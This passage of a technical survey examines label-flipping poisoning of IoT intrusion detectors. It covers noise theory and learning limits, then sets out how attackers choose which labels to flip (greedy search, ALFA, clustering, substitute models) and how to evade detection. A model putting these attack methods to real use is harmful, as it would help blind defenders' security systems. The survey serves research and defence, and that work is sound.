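Random flips are harmless to the ideal IDS only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a missed attack is three times as bad as a false alarm. The IDS should then raise an alarm wherever $h(x)$ exceeds 0.25. After random flips of 30% of all labels, the share labelled "attack" is $0.4\,h(x) + 0.3$. This share is never below 0.3, so an IDS that keeps its threshold at 0.25 raises an alarm on every flow. *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (2019) uses the same flip rate and weighting in a counter-example to the idea that random flips never matter.

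### The cost in data

No real IDS has unlimited data, and random flips make the data it has less informative. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much less. They imagined a learner that compares candidate rules and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. If each label flips with probability $r$, the correct rule disagrees with a share $r$ of them. A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of flows disagrees with

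$$d(1-r) + (1-d)\,r = r + d\,(1-2r).$$

When all labels are correct, a rule that misclassifies 5% of flows disagrees with 5% of the labels, and the correct rule disagrees with none. After 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the two rules disagree with 32% and 30% of them, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to two. The number of examples needed to tell two rates apart grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap, so randomly flipping a fraction $r$ of the labels multiplies the data the learner needs by $1/(1-2r)^2$.

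| Random flips, as a share of all labels | Gap that remains | Data needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

These multipliers are rates of growth, not forecasts for a particular detector. Newer work also supports them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, define the relative signal strength of a flow. For two classes, this is the noisy probability's distance from one half divided by the true probability's distance from one half. In the example, it is $(0.56-0.5)/(0.65-0.5) = 0.4$, or $1-2r$. The paper proves nearly matching upper and lower limits on the extra error, and both imply the same inverse-square multiplier.

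The result also distinguishes the two attacks. Where flips have reversed the majority, as in the row with 455 attack labels, the signal strength is zero, and more data only strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer. In the worst case, no method trained on those labels alone can do better there than random guessing. A network operator who suspects random errors can collect more traffic, but that wouldn't help against one-directional flips in ambiguous traffic.

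Zhu and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, training as if every label were correct is close to the best strategy. One obstacle is that the learner in the theory finds the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, and Angluin and Laird proved that this search is intractable in general, even for very simple rules. Practical methods minimise a smoother penalty instead, and some of these penalties work poorly when labels are flipped. Boosting, for example, builds a classifier in stages and gives more weight to the examples that earlier stages got wrong, which will include the flipped ones. Natarajan and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that a broad family of such methods is inherently ill-suited to random label noise. By contrast, Ghosh (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, finds that the mean absolute error is inherently robust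 to it. Two detectors trained on the same poisoned file may therefore differ only because they use different penalty functions.

### Memorised labels

A flexible model can also learn the wrong labels one by one. The simplest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new flow the label of the most similar flow in the training set. Suppose the true classes are perfectly distinct and random flips have hit 30% of all labels. The classifier is then wrong 30% of the time, however much data it has, because it copies the nearest flow's label even if that label was flipped. If the five nearest flows vote, the error falls to 16%, and with fifteen it falls to 5%, because the correct labels usually outnumber the flipped ones. However, *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* points out that if the flip rates differ by class, the classical voting method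 no longer converges on the best answer as data accumulate.

Neural networks do some of both. *Planning to Learn* (2026) followed a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. On the mislabelled images, the network's probability for the false label fell early in training and then rose until the end. The network learned the general pattern first and memorised the exceptions later. An alternative penalty that lets a network stop fitting such examples beat the standard one by 0.1 percentage points at 10% flips and by 2.7 points at 50%. On a larger image network, the advantage grew from 3.3 to 7.3 points. The sizes of these effects may not carry over from images to network flows, but the late memorisation suggests that stopping training early would help.

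*Deep lifts* (2026) notes that models which fit noisy labels perfectly typically show "tempered overfitting", meaning that their error settles between the best achievable level and that of guessing. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves results of this kind for networks that sort examples into two classes, with stronger guarantees when the flips are independent of the features. These results are somewhat reassuring for a defender who faces careless labelling, but less so if an attacker wants one particular error, because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, a deep network can memorise poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse on ordinary ones.

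### Six classes instead of two

Many IDSs name the type of attack, so they choose among several labels. Suppose there are six labels, one for benign traffic and five for types of attack, and random flips replace 30% of all labels with one of the other five, each equally likely. A flow whose true type is not in doubt keeps its label 70% of the time and gets each of the other labels 6% of the time, so the true label is still by far the most common.

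Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, give the formula for ambiguous flows too. If $m_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$, there are $c$ classes and $r$ is the flip rate over all labels, the share with label $k$ becomes

$$\left(1-\frac{c\,r}{c-1}\right) m_k(x) + \frac{r}{c-1}.$$

With six classes and 30% flips this is $0.64\,m_k(x) + 0.06$. Every class gains the same 0.06, so the top class stays the same, and its lead keeps 64% of its size, compared with 40% when there are two classes. By the inverse-square rule, the learner needs 2.4 times as much data, compared with 6.25 times for two classes. The top class stays the same until the flip rate reaches $(c-1)/c$, or five sixths for six classes. *rSDNet* (2026), a method for training networks that tolerate label errors, has a guarantee that also holds only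 below this rate.

This makes a multi-class detector look very robust, but only because the errors are spread over five wrong classes. If the attacker gives them all the same wrong label, for instance by changing "port scan" to "benign", the tipping point for unambiguous flows drops back to one half, however many classes there are. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) states that the best classifier stays the same if and only if, for every kind of flow, the most probable true class is still the most common label after flipping. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) derives related conditions for flips that depend on both class and features.

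An attacker can break that condition locally by changing only a few labels. Suppose one camera's scanning pattern makes up 1% of the training flows and is always an attack. Relabelling 51% of those flows as benign changes only 0.51% of all labels, but it causes the pattern to be classified as benign. Angluin and Laird noted in 1988 that an average flip rate below one half is no protection if the rate for some examples is above one half.

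Oyen and colleagues tested evenly spread and concentrated flips on artificial data with up to ten classes and 100 training points per class. A small neural network withstood evenly spread flips up to about the predicted tipping points. But it lost significant accuracy with only 10% and 20% of all labels flipped when the flips were concentrated on points far from the class boundaries and changed each label to the most plausible other class. Such flips can create a new boundary inside a class, whereas flips near an existing boundary affect points that were already ambiguous. Oyen and colleagues conclude that any test whose flips ignore the features is optimistic about robustness, and much of the experimental work on IoT data uses such flips. How an attacker finds the best labels to flip is a separate computational problem.

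### Limits against a deliberate attacker

Theory can also set limits that hold against any attacker. In the malicious-error model, each training example has a fixed probability of falling into the attacker's hands, and the attacker may then replace it with anything, features and label together. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove that a learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ only if this probability is less than

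$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For a 5% error target the limit is 4.76%. More data and more computing power do not raise it.

The proof constructs two scenarios that produce the same training data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 genuine attack flows and 1,000 genuine benign flows. In each class, 950 are easy to recognise. The other 50 attacks are all of kind A, and the other 50 benign flows are all of kind B. The attacker adds 50 flows of kind A labelled "benign" and 50 of kind B labelled "attack", so 100 of the 2,100 rows, or 4.76%, are planted. Both kinds now appear 50 times with each label. In a second scenario, where A is benign and B is the attack, the attacker can produce the same file. No algorithm can tell the two scenarios apart, so a deterministic detector will be wrong on at least 5% of one class in at least one of them.

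The attacker in this example planted rows, which is more like what an infected device could do than what a database administrator could do. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) covers the administrator's case, in which the attacker sees the whole dataset and chooses which labels to flip but cannot change the features. If the attacker flips a fraction $\eta$ of all labels, the best error that a detector can guarantee is $2\eta$ if it always gives the same answer for the same input. For example, if one kind of flow makes up 5% of traffic and the attacker flips half of its labels, the flip rate is 2.5%. The labels for that kind are then evenly split, and a detector that guesses wrong misclassifies 5% of all traffic, which is twice the flip rate.

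Blanc also shows that detectors do better if their outputs can be random or, equivalently, probabilities. In the last example, a detector that classified each disputed flow at random, with equal probability, would be wrong on 2.5% of traffic whichever answer was correct.

| What the attacker can do | Best error with fixed answers | Best error with random answers | Attacker's share that permits 5% error |
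|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a random share $\eta$ of examples | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\tfrac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 4.8% fixed, 9.1% random |
| Choose a share $\eta$ of labels and flip them | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ | 2.5% fixed, 5% random |
| Choose a share $\eta$ of examples and change anything | $2\eta$ | $\tfrac32\,\eta$ | 2.5% fixed, 3.3% random |

For a detector with fixed answers, being free to choose examples matters more than being free to alter features. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts all such attackers with random flips. Given enough data, many learning methods can reach any desired accuracy despite random flips at a rate below one half, but when an adversary controls part of the data, the error essentially cannot fall below the share it controls.

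These are worst cases, and results on real traffic may be better. The $2\eta$ limit depends on a single kind of flow that recurs with identical features and makes up a noticeable part of the data. Blanc shows that without such repetition, fixed answers can do about as well as random ones. Repetitive device traffic might well contain such flows.

Kearns and Li also show that, for learners that see examples of only one class, the limit of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ applies even if the contamination is accidental and consists of ordinary examples from the other class. This affects detectors that learn only from normal traffic, such as the baseline systems for home routers. A learner with labelled examples of both classes can notice when an example belongs to the other class, but a detector trained on a baseline recording has no such comparison, so a few per cent of attack traffic can rule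 out any guarantee.

### When one class is rare

Most of the percentages above are shares of all labels, so they understate what an attacker can do to a small class. If 2,000 of 100,000 training flows are benign, an attacker can relabel all of them as attacks by changing only 2% of the labels. The model then has no benign examples to learn from and classifies every flow as an attack, just as the majority-class baseline does.

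If benign flows are easy to tell from attacks, an attacker can make the ideal classifier label all of them as attacks by relabelling just over half of each kind of benign flow. This changes about 1% of all labels.

Random flips are less efficient, but class imbalance magnifies their effect too. If they hit 2% of the same 100,000 labels, about 40 benign flows become "attacks" and 1,960 attacks become "benign". Half of the 3,920 flows now labelled benign are attacks. By the formula of Menon and colleagues, that halves the signal for a learner that minimises balanced error. With equal classes, the same 2% would leave 96% of the signal.

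An attacker who wants to hide one rare type of attack needs to flip even fewer labels. A type that makes up 0.15% of the 100,000 flows has 150 examples, so relabelling 76 of them as benign, or 0.076% of all labels, is enough to make benign their majority label. This is far below every limit in the table above but doesn't contradict them. As *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out, the classic limits concern an attacker who wants to raise the overall error rate, not one who targets particular test examples.

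## How an attacker chooses which labels to flip

An attacker who wants to hide one type of network scan already knows which labels to flip. An attacker who wants to make a detector worse in general has a harder choice, because the harm from one flip depends on the trained model, which also depends on all the other flips.

### Training inside an optimisation

Call the two classes −1 and +1. Let $z_i$ equal 1 if the attacker flips the label of training row $i$ and 0 if not, so that the label in the poisoned file is $\tilde y_i = y_i(1-2z_i)$. With at most $p$ flips, the attacker looks for

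$$\max_{z}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_{w(z)}(x'_j),\,y'_j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\le p$$

$$\text{and}\quad w(z)=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

The last formula describes the owner's ordinary training, which finds the parameters that best fit the labels in the file. The first describes the attacker's search for the flips that give the trained model the highest average penalty on $m$ correctly labelled validation examples, which are not used in training. This is a bilevel problem. To score each set of flips at the upper level, the attacker has to solve the lower level by training a model.

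An attacker who wants one specific error can use the same structure. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the attacker assigns the desired wrong label to the example to be misclassified and minimises the penalty instead of maximising it.

Trying every set of flips is impractical even on tiny datasets. There are about $1.73 \times 10^{13}$ ways to choose 10 labels out of 100, so an attacker who could train a thousand models a second would need almost 550 years. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 examples. There were more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Choosing flips is a two-level problem, because the attacker has to judge each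 set of flips by the model that results from training on it. They note that even the simplest two-level problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

The best set of labels to flip is hard to find because, in most models, each flip changes the effect of the next. It is easy to find when flips don't interact. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) deals with models in which each flip reduces the right answer's lead on a given test example by a fixed amount. The attacker can sort the flips by that amount and make the largest ones first until the prediction changes. If "attack" leads "benign" by 10 points and the available flips take off 6, 5, 3 and 1, the first two are enough, and no single flip would be. However, this method only finds the fewest flips needed to change one prediction.

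### One label at a time

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, give up on the best set and build a good one step by step:

1. Flip one label, train the model on the altered file and record its loss on the validation set.
2. Put that label back and do the same for every other label that is still unflipped.
3. Keep the flip that produced the highest loss.
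4. Start again from the altered file, and continue until there are $p$ flips.

For 10 flips among 100 labels, the first round needs 100 training runs, the second 99 and the tenth 91, for a total of 955. The exact search needs about 18 billion times as many.

The greedy choice is the only way Paudice and colleagues describe to reduce the computation, and their experiments were small. They used three standard datasets of breast tumours, spam emails and handwritten digits (only ones and sevens). For each dataset they drew ten random splits, with 100 examples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing. The model was a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight boundary. Flipping 20% of the training labels raised the average error by a factor of 2.8 on the tumours, 4.5 on the spam and 6.0 on the digits.

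These increases in error show that the attack works, but not how much choosing the labels carefully contributed, because the paper doesn't compare the attack with flipping 20 labels at random. A sixfold increase may also be small in absolute terms if the model trained on clean data made few errors. None of the datasets comes from connected devices.

The method also scales badly. If an intrusion detection system trains on 100,000 flows, the plain greedy method would need about 99.5 million training runs to flip 1% of the labels. At one second per run, that would take just over three years, and each run may well take longer.

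Greedy search can also miss flips that do harm only in combination. Suppose a classifier labels each flow by a majority vote of its three nearest neighbours, and all three have the correct label for that flow. Flipping one label does not change the prediction, but flipping two does. An attacker who only counted errors would see no difference between the candidates in the first round. Paudice and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring loss, which can rise before any prediction changes, but they acknowledge that the chosen flips may not be the best possible set.

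### From support vector machines to other models

The early work concerned support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM places its boundary to leave the widest margin between the classes, and only some of the training examples, called support vectors, determine its position. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) introduced label flipping as an attack on SVMs in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), they chose to flip the labels of examples that were not support vectors, because such examples are likely to become support vectors once mislabeled.

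Xiao, Xiao and Eckert added the two-level formulation with a budget and an approximate solution, ALFA. It searches for labels that fit the clean model very poorly but that a newly trained model could fit well. To make the search manageable, ALFA first allows fractional flips, alternates between adjusting them and adjusting the model, and finally flips the labels with the largest fractions. The search took about three seconds for 300 examples. On two artificial patterns with 100 training examples each, 20 flips raised the error of an SVM with a curved boundary from 3.2% to 32.4% on one and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other, while 20 random flips hardly changed it.

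Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, extended the attack to a broader family of models and to any goal the attacker can express as a model of their own. Their method, projected gradient ascent, also starts with fractional flips. At each step it shifts them to bring the victim's model closer to the attacker's, scales them back to fit the budget, turns the largest into real flips and retrains. Each step requires only one training run, however many labels there are. On a dataset of 10,000 examples, flipping 30% of all labels cut an SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30%.

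A greedy search can miss interactions between flips. One method in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, grows several sets of flips in parallel and looks for flips whose effects reinforce one another.

The lower level is harder to solve for neural networks. Goldblum and colleagues explain that early attacks relied on solving the training problem exactly, which is not possible for a neural network, so later ones approximate the solution with a few training steps. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) instead chooses flips separately in each training round, without looking ahead. Each round moves the network's parameters a little in a direction determined by the data, and the attacker flips the labels that turn this direction as far as possible from the one the correct labels would give. This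 takes much less computation than retraining for each candidate, but the best flips for one round may not be the best over the whole training run.

### Rules that need less knowledge

Most attackers in IoT research do not optimise anything. They follow a rule for picking rows.

| Rule | What the attacker must know | What the flips leave in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing beyond how to change a label | Isolated errors in every class |
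| One-directional | Which rows are attacks | Fewer attacks than expected |
| One attack category only | The category of each row | A category that shrinks or disappears |
| Nearest to the boundary | The features and the model, or a substitute | Errors that look like honest mistakes |
| Farthest from the boundary | The features and the model, or a substitute | Labels that contradict all similar rows |
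| By cluster | The features and a way to group rows | A patch of similar rows with the same wrong label |
| Greedy or optimised | The training data, features, learning method and a validation set | Often extreme points, sometimes in groups |

Random flips are the usual baseline. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, reports that they can be far from the most damaging choice.

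An attacker needs only the existing labels to make one-directional flips. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses them as its simplest label-changing attack, turning a chosen fraction of malicious rows benign. These flips also lower the share of attacks in the data, which can reveal them. If half of 10,000 flows are attacks, relabelling 1,000 of them as benign cuts the share from 50% to 40%, whereas flipping 1,000 labels at random keeps it near 50%. An owner who launched the attacks in a laboratory would know how many to expect and could notice the drop, but the owner of a home gateway would not know.

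Some attacks add a condition on the features. In *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (2022), the attacker relabels malware as benign if certain features have values above zero. The attacker needs access to the dataset and its list of features, but not to the model.

Flipping the labels of only one category suits an attacker with a particular plan, such as scanning the network later. In the threat model of *GShield* (2025), a defence for federated learning, a malicious client relabels every example of a source class in its own data as a target class, but has no control over the server or the other clients. The source class then disappears from that client's data, which need not look odd because many honest gateways will never have seen that type of attack.

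Flipping labels in a rare category barely changes overall accuracy. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), trucks made up about 3% of the vehicle sounds. Relabelling 48 of them as cars changed 0.5% of all training labels and left accuracy at 87.6%.

With more than two classes, the attacker must also pick the new label. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* suggests the class with the largest training loss, which is the class the model scores as least plausible for that example. An attacker who wants scans to pass as normal traffic, however, must label them "benign".

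An attacker who chooses by cluster groups rows with similar features and flips the labels of most or all of a group. In the earlier example of one camera's scanning pattern, the attacker relabelled 51% of a single group and left the rest of the data alone. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, since any standard clustering program can find the groups from the features. In the method of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, a cluster is instead a set of flips with a joint effect on the error, and the rows need not resemble each other.

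Nearest-first and farthest-first flipping choose labels by their points' distance from the classifier's boundary, and researchers disagree about which does more harm. *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (2021) predicted that flips close to an SVM's boundary would have the larger effect. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found nearest-first flipping the least effective of the rules they tried, because a standard SVM tolerates some errors near its boundary. They describe nearest-first flips as the work of a careless labeller who gets difficult cases wrong, and farthest-first flips as the work of a malicious one who mislabels easy cases.

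Their figures also suggest that a simple rule can do nearly as well as an optimised attack. They counted the flips needed to reduce an SVM to guessing on ten datasets, with 300 training examples each. When the boundary was straight, farthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA on four datasets, more on five and the same number on one. When it was curved, ALFA needed fewer on all ten. An attacker who faces a simple linear detector may therefore gain little from optimising, if they can work out which flows are far from its boundary.

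Farthest-first can also raise the error too far. On some datasets the error exceeded 50%, so an owner who noticed could recover a useful two-class detector by reversing its answers. ALFA held the error at about 50%, where reversing the answers would not help.

### Attackers who have to guess the model

Paudice and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning method, its loss function, the training data and the features. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic but defend it as a worst case. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, divide attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including any defence. A grey-box attacker may know the model and its training data but not the defence, and a black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. Ramirez and colleagues classify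 the greedy attack as white-box, but by their own definition it is closer to grey-box, because the attacker chooses the flips without considering the defence.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can practise on a substitute. Zhao and colleagues designed flips against five types of model and then used each set of flips to poison eight types. The budget was 30% of all training labels. Part of their results for spam emails, given as the accuracy of the poisoned model, looks like this:

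| Substitute | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Curved (RBF) SVM | Decision tree | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 45% | 47% | 55% | 68% | 35% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 48% | 67% | 69% | 33% |
| Curved (RBF) SVM | 83% | 81% | 54% | 71% | 78% |

Flips designed against a linear model also damaged the other models, while those designed against a nonlinear model often failed against others. In the most extreme case, on a dataset of skin colours, flips designed against a nonlinear SVM reduced its accuracy to 38% but left a linear SVM at 94%. An attacker who doesn't know the target model should therefore design the flips against a linear one.

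The nearest-neighbour results are less informative. Those models scored between 69% and 75% whichever substitute the attacker used, and in most cases almost exactly 70%, the share of labels left unflipped. They may have just copied the flipped labels.

In these tests the attacker did not know the type of model but had the victim's own training data, which a botnet operator rarely would. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes a weaker attacker who can also use substitute data. This attacker might buy the same camera as the victim, record its normal traffic and some attacks, train a linear model on the recording and use it to estimate which of the reachable flows are farthest from the boundary. How well this works depends on how closely the recording resembles the victim's data, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

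In federated learning, a malicious client does not have to guess where the decision boundary is, because it receives the current model and can compute how far each of its own flows is from the boundary. But it does not have the other clients' data. Goldblum and colleagues describe such attackers as strong because they completely control their own data and updates, but weak because they see only a small part of the training data.

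### Damage against detection

The flips that do the most harm per label tend to be the easiest to find. For example, a linear detector can be trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-\tilde y_i f_w(x_i))$, where $f_w(x_i)$ is the detector's score. A score above zero means "attack", and a larger one means that the flow is farther from the boundary. If an attacker relabels a flow with a score of 0.2 as benign, the penalty rises from 0.8 to 1.2. For a flow with a score of 5, it rises from 0 to 6. Moving the boundary towards the second flow can therefore reduce the penalty much more, but it also causes the detector to misclassify many correctly labelled flows.

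A flexible model may memorise a single distant flip without changing its predictions in the surrounding region, so distant flips do extra harm mainly to models with a fairly rigid boundary.

Flips far from the decision boundary are also easier to detect. A flow deep inside the attack class resembles other attacks, so a "benign" label on it differs from the labels of all its neighbours. Paudice and colleagues expect an aggressive attacker to choose such points, and they based their defence, nearest-neighbour relabelling, on that expectation. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-dimensional illustration with 100 points. Most of the flipped points were extreme, and they formed two groups, so a defender who had found one could look for more nearby. A wrong label near the boundary, where labels are already mixed, is harder to notice but also does less damage.

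An attacker can include the risk of discovery in the optimisation. In the formulation of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, each flip has a cost $c_i$, and the limit on the number of flips becomes a limit on their total cost:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i z_i \le C.$$

Suppose a flip near the class boundary does 1 unit of damage and carries 1 unit of risk, while a flip deep inside a class does 3 units of damage and carries 5 units of risk. An attacker who accepts at most 10 units of risk can make two deep flips or ten shallow ones. If damage simply adds up, the deep flips do 6 units and the shallow ones 10, so the cautious attacker does better with the individually weaker flips. In their experiments, though, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert counted every flip as 1 toward the attacker's limit, and Paudice and colleagues left attackers who try to avoid detection for future work. These early results therefore describe attackers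 who ignore the risk of detection.

*Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022) describes an attacker who wants to maximise the model's loss while keeping the attack hard to detect, and who could run it on a phone or wristband as the device collects data. The attacker draws subsets of examples at random instead of searching all of them, stops once a condition is met and gives each chosen example a random wrong label. Choosing labels at random can work against the aim of staying hidden. A "laying" example might become "walking", which would be easier to spot than "sitting" because motion data from someone lying still look nothing like data from someone walking.

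Flipping a whole cluster of labels lets an attacker do more damage without a matching rise in visibility. Suppose a defender compares each flow's label with those of its ten nearest neighbours. If the attacker flips one label among 40 similar scans, it disagrees with all ten. If the attacker flips all 40, each scan's neighbours have the same wrong label and the comparison finds nothing. If the attacker flips 30, most neighbours of the ten correctly labelled scans may now be labelled "benign", and a defence that relabels by majority could mislabel those ten too. The damage stays within that group of flows, which is enough for an attacker who wants only those scans to get through.

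Some optimised flips also lack the pattern that a defender might look for. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* examines FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. FLIP searches for labels that make a model trained on clean images develop like one that already has the backdoor, and then rounds the result to ordinary flips. When FLIP made 1,500 flips to have trucks classified as deer, a defender who inspected only the truck images would have missed 203 of them, and one who looked only for false "deer" labels would have missed 291.

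## The datasets used to study the attack

Researchers who study label flipping on connected devices usually download a labelled dataset rather than record their own traffic, then change some of the labels and train models on the result. Their findings therefore depend on how well the dataset's features separate the classes, how many examples each class has and how many labels were already wrong. In *Intelligent defense at the edge*, Kumar and Jerlin (2026) reviewed 114 journal articles on IoT intrusion detection and found that CICIDS2017, ToN_IoT, CICIoT2023 and Bot-IoT were the most used datasets. Other common choices are N-BaIoT, Edge-IIoTset, IoTID20 and, for wearables, UCI HAR.

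### What the main datasets contain

Koroniotis, Moustafa and colleagues (2018) created the Bot-IoT dataset using virtual machines at UNSW Canberra, with no physical IoT devices, as described in *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things*. Software simulated a weather station, a fridge, a thermostat, a garage door and motion-activated lights, while four other machines carried out scanning, flooding and data-theft attacks.

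To create the N-BaIoT dataset, Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues infected nine real products, including doorbells, cameras and a thermostat, with Mirai and BASHLITE, two families of IoT malware (*N-BaIoT*, 2018). For every packet, their software writes a row of 115 features: 23 statistics for each of five periods, from the last 100 milliseconds to the last minute. The University of California, Irvine's page for the dataset, *detection_of_IoT_botnet_attacks_N_BaIoT* (2018), lists 7,062,606 rows.

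Ferrag and colleagues recorded Edge-IIoTset on a physical testbed of sensors, gateways and industrial control equipment. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) reports that nearly all published work with the dataset uses one of its two ready-made files, a smaller one for traditional machine learning and a larger one for deep learning.

CICIoT2023 has the most devices of these datasets. Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) set up 105 devices in a laboratory and used seven Raspberry Pis to attack the others in 33 ways.

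| Dataset | Maker and year | Devices | Rows | Features | Classes | Larger of benign and attack | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT | UNSW Canberra, 2018 | 5, simulated | 73,370,443 | 29, plus 14 derived | Benign and 10 attacks | Attack, 99.99% | Source and destination addresses |
| N-BaIoT | Meidan and colleagues, 2018 | 9, real | 7,062,606 | 115 | Benign and 10 attacks | Attack, 92.1% | Whether the device was infected |
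| Edge-IIoTset, small file | Ferrag and colleagues, 2022 | Physical testbed | 157,800 | 61 | Benign and 14 attacks | Attack, 84.6% | Which recording the row came from |
| Edge-IIoTset, large file | Ferrag and colleagues, 2022 | Physical testbed | 2,219,201 | 61 | Benign and 14 attacks | Benign, 72.8% | Which recording the row came from |
| CICIoT2023 | Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, 2023 | 105, real | About 46.7 million | 46 or 39 | Benign and 33 attacks | Attack, 97.7% | Which attack was running |

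The shares are for two classes, benign and attack, and are very different when each type of attack is its own class. The largest class in Bot-IoT is then UDP flood, with 28.2% of the rows. The largest in CICIoT2023 is ICMP flood, with 15.3%, according to *Intrusion Detection Framework for Internet of Things with Rule Induction*.

The size of CICIoT2023 is approximate because the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which made the dataset, gives no total on its web page, *CIC IoT dataset 2023*. The total can be estimated from the page's statistics for a column that marks Telnet traffic. The column's mean of 0.0000000214 and standard deviation of 0.00014635 are what a single 1 among about 46.7 million rows would produce. The page lists 46 features, and *Anomaly detection in IoT-based healthcare* describes 169 files with 46 attributes. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, found 309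 files, 39 features and 46,776,700 rows, and *Intrusion Detection Framework* reports 45,019,234 rows, also with 39 features. At least two editions are probably in circulation, so the dataset's name alone does not show which one a study used.

The name ToN_IoT is even less specific because it covers four UNSW datasets, which contain sensor readings, network traffic, Windows logs and Linux logs. UNSW's *New Generations of Internet of Things Datasets for Cybersecurity Applications* describes the extension of the Canberra testbed that produced them. UNSW also offers a smaller sample of each dataset for training and testing models, and each sample has its own count of normal and attack records.

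IoTID20 reuses the packet recordings of the *IoT Network Intrusion Dataset*, including the botnet packets that researchers generated on a laptop. UCI HAR contains motion data from thirty volunteers who wore a phone at the waist while they walked, went up and down stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The experimenters labelled the data from video. The six activities have roughly equal numbers of examples, so a classifier that always predicted the same activity would be right less than a fifth of the time.

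### How a laboratory produces labels

Bot-IoT contains 73 million flows, too many to label by hand, so they were loaded into a database and labelled with queries based on their source and destination addresses. This was possible because the addresses of the attacking and victim machines were known, and the experiment was set up so that only attack traffic passed between the two groups. Each type of attack was scheduled for a different time, so the time of an attack flow identified its type.

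Meidan and colleagues used timing to separate benign traffic from attack traffic. They recorded each device's benign traffic immediately after installing the device, so that the traffic would be free of malware, and recorded its attack traffic after infecting it. Neto and colleagues recorded 16 hours of benign traffic with no attack under way. They then ran a separate experiment for each attack and labeled everything they captured during the experiment as that attack.

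These labeling rules take little effort to apply, and they are mostly right for floods, because nearly all packets in the recording belong to the flood. They are less precise for attacks that generate less traffic. For example, if a Raspberry Pi scans a camera for vulnerabilities while a smart speaker on the same network fetches the weather forecast, any of the speaker's packets in the recording are also labeled "vulnerability scan", which amounts to a benign-to-attack flip.

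Labelling traffic by schedule also depends on accurate clocks. If an attack runs from 10:00 to 10:20 but the recorder's clock is two minutes slow, the first two minutes of the attack fall outside the labelled period and two minutes of ordinary traffic fall inside it. With a steady rate of flows, 10% of the attack's flows would be labelled benign, all of them at the start of the attack rather than scattered at random. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that some datasets have incorrect timestamps or give attack times that conflict with their documentation.

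The information used to label the data can also end up among the features. Bot-IoT's columns include the source address, destination address and start time, and a model trained on them can reproduce the labelling rule without learning anything about attacks. Researchers usually drop addresses for this reason, but less obvious columns may remain. The ten best features that Koroniotis and colleagues chose for their own models included the sequence number that the flow-extraction program assigns. In a dataset whose makers ran attacks one after another, this number may partly indicate when a flow occurred.

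### Why the classes separate so easily

Some of the separation between benign and attack traffic is real. A flood sends packets far faster than a thermostat does, and most devices do only a few things. Meidan and colleagues trained a detector for each device on benign traffic alone, without any attack labels. The detectors caught every attack and raised false alarms on an average of 0.7% of benign cases.

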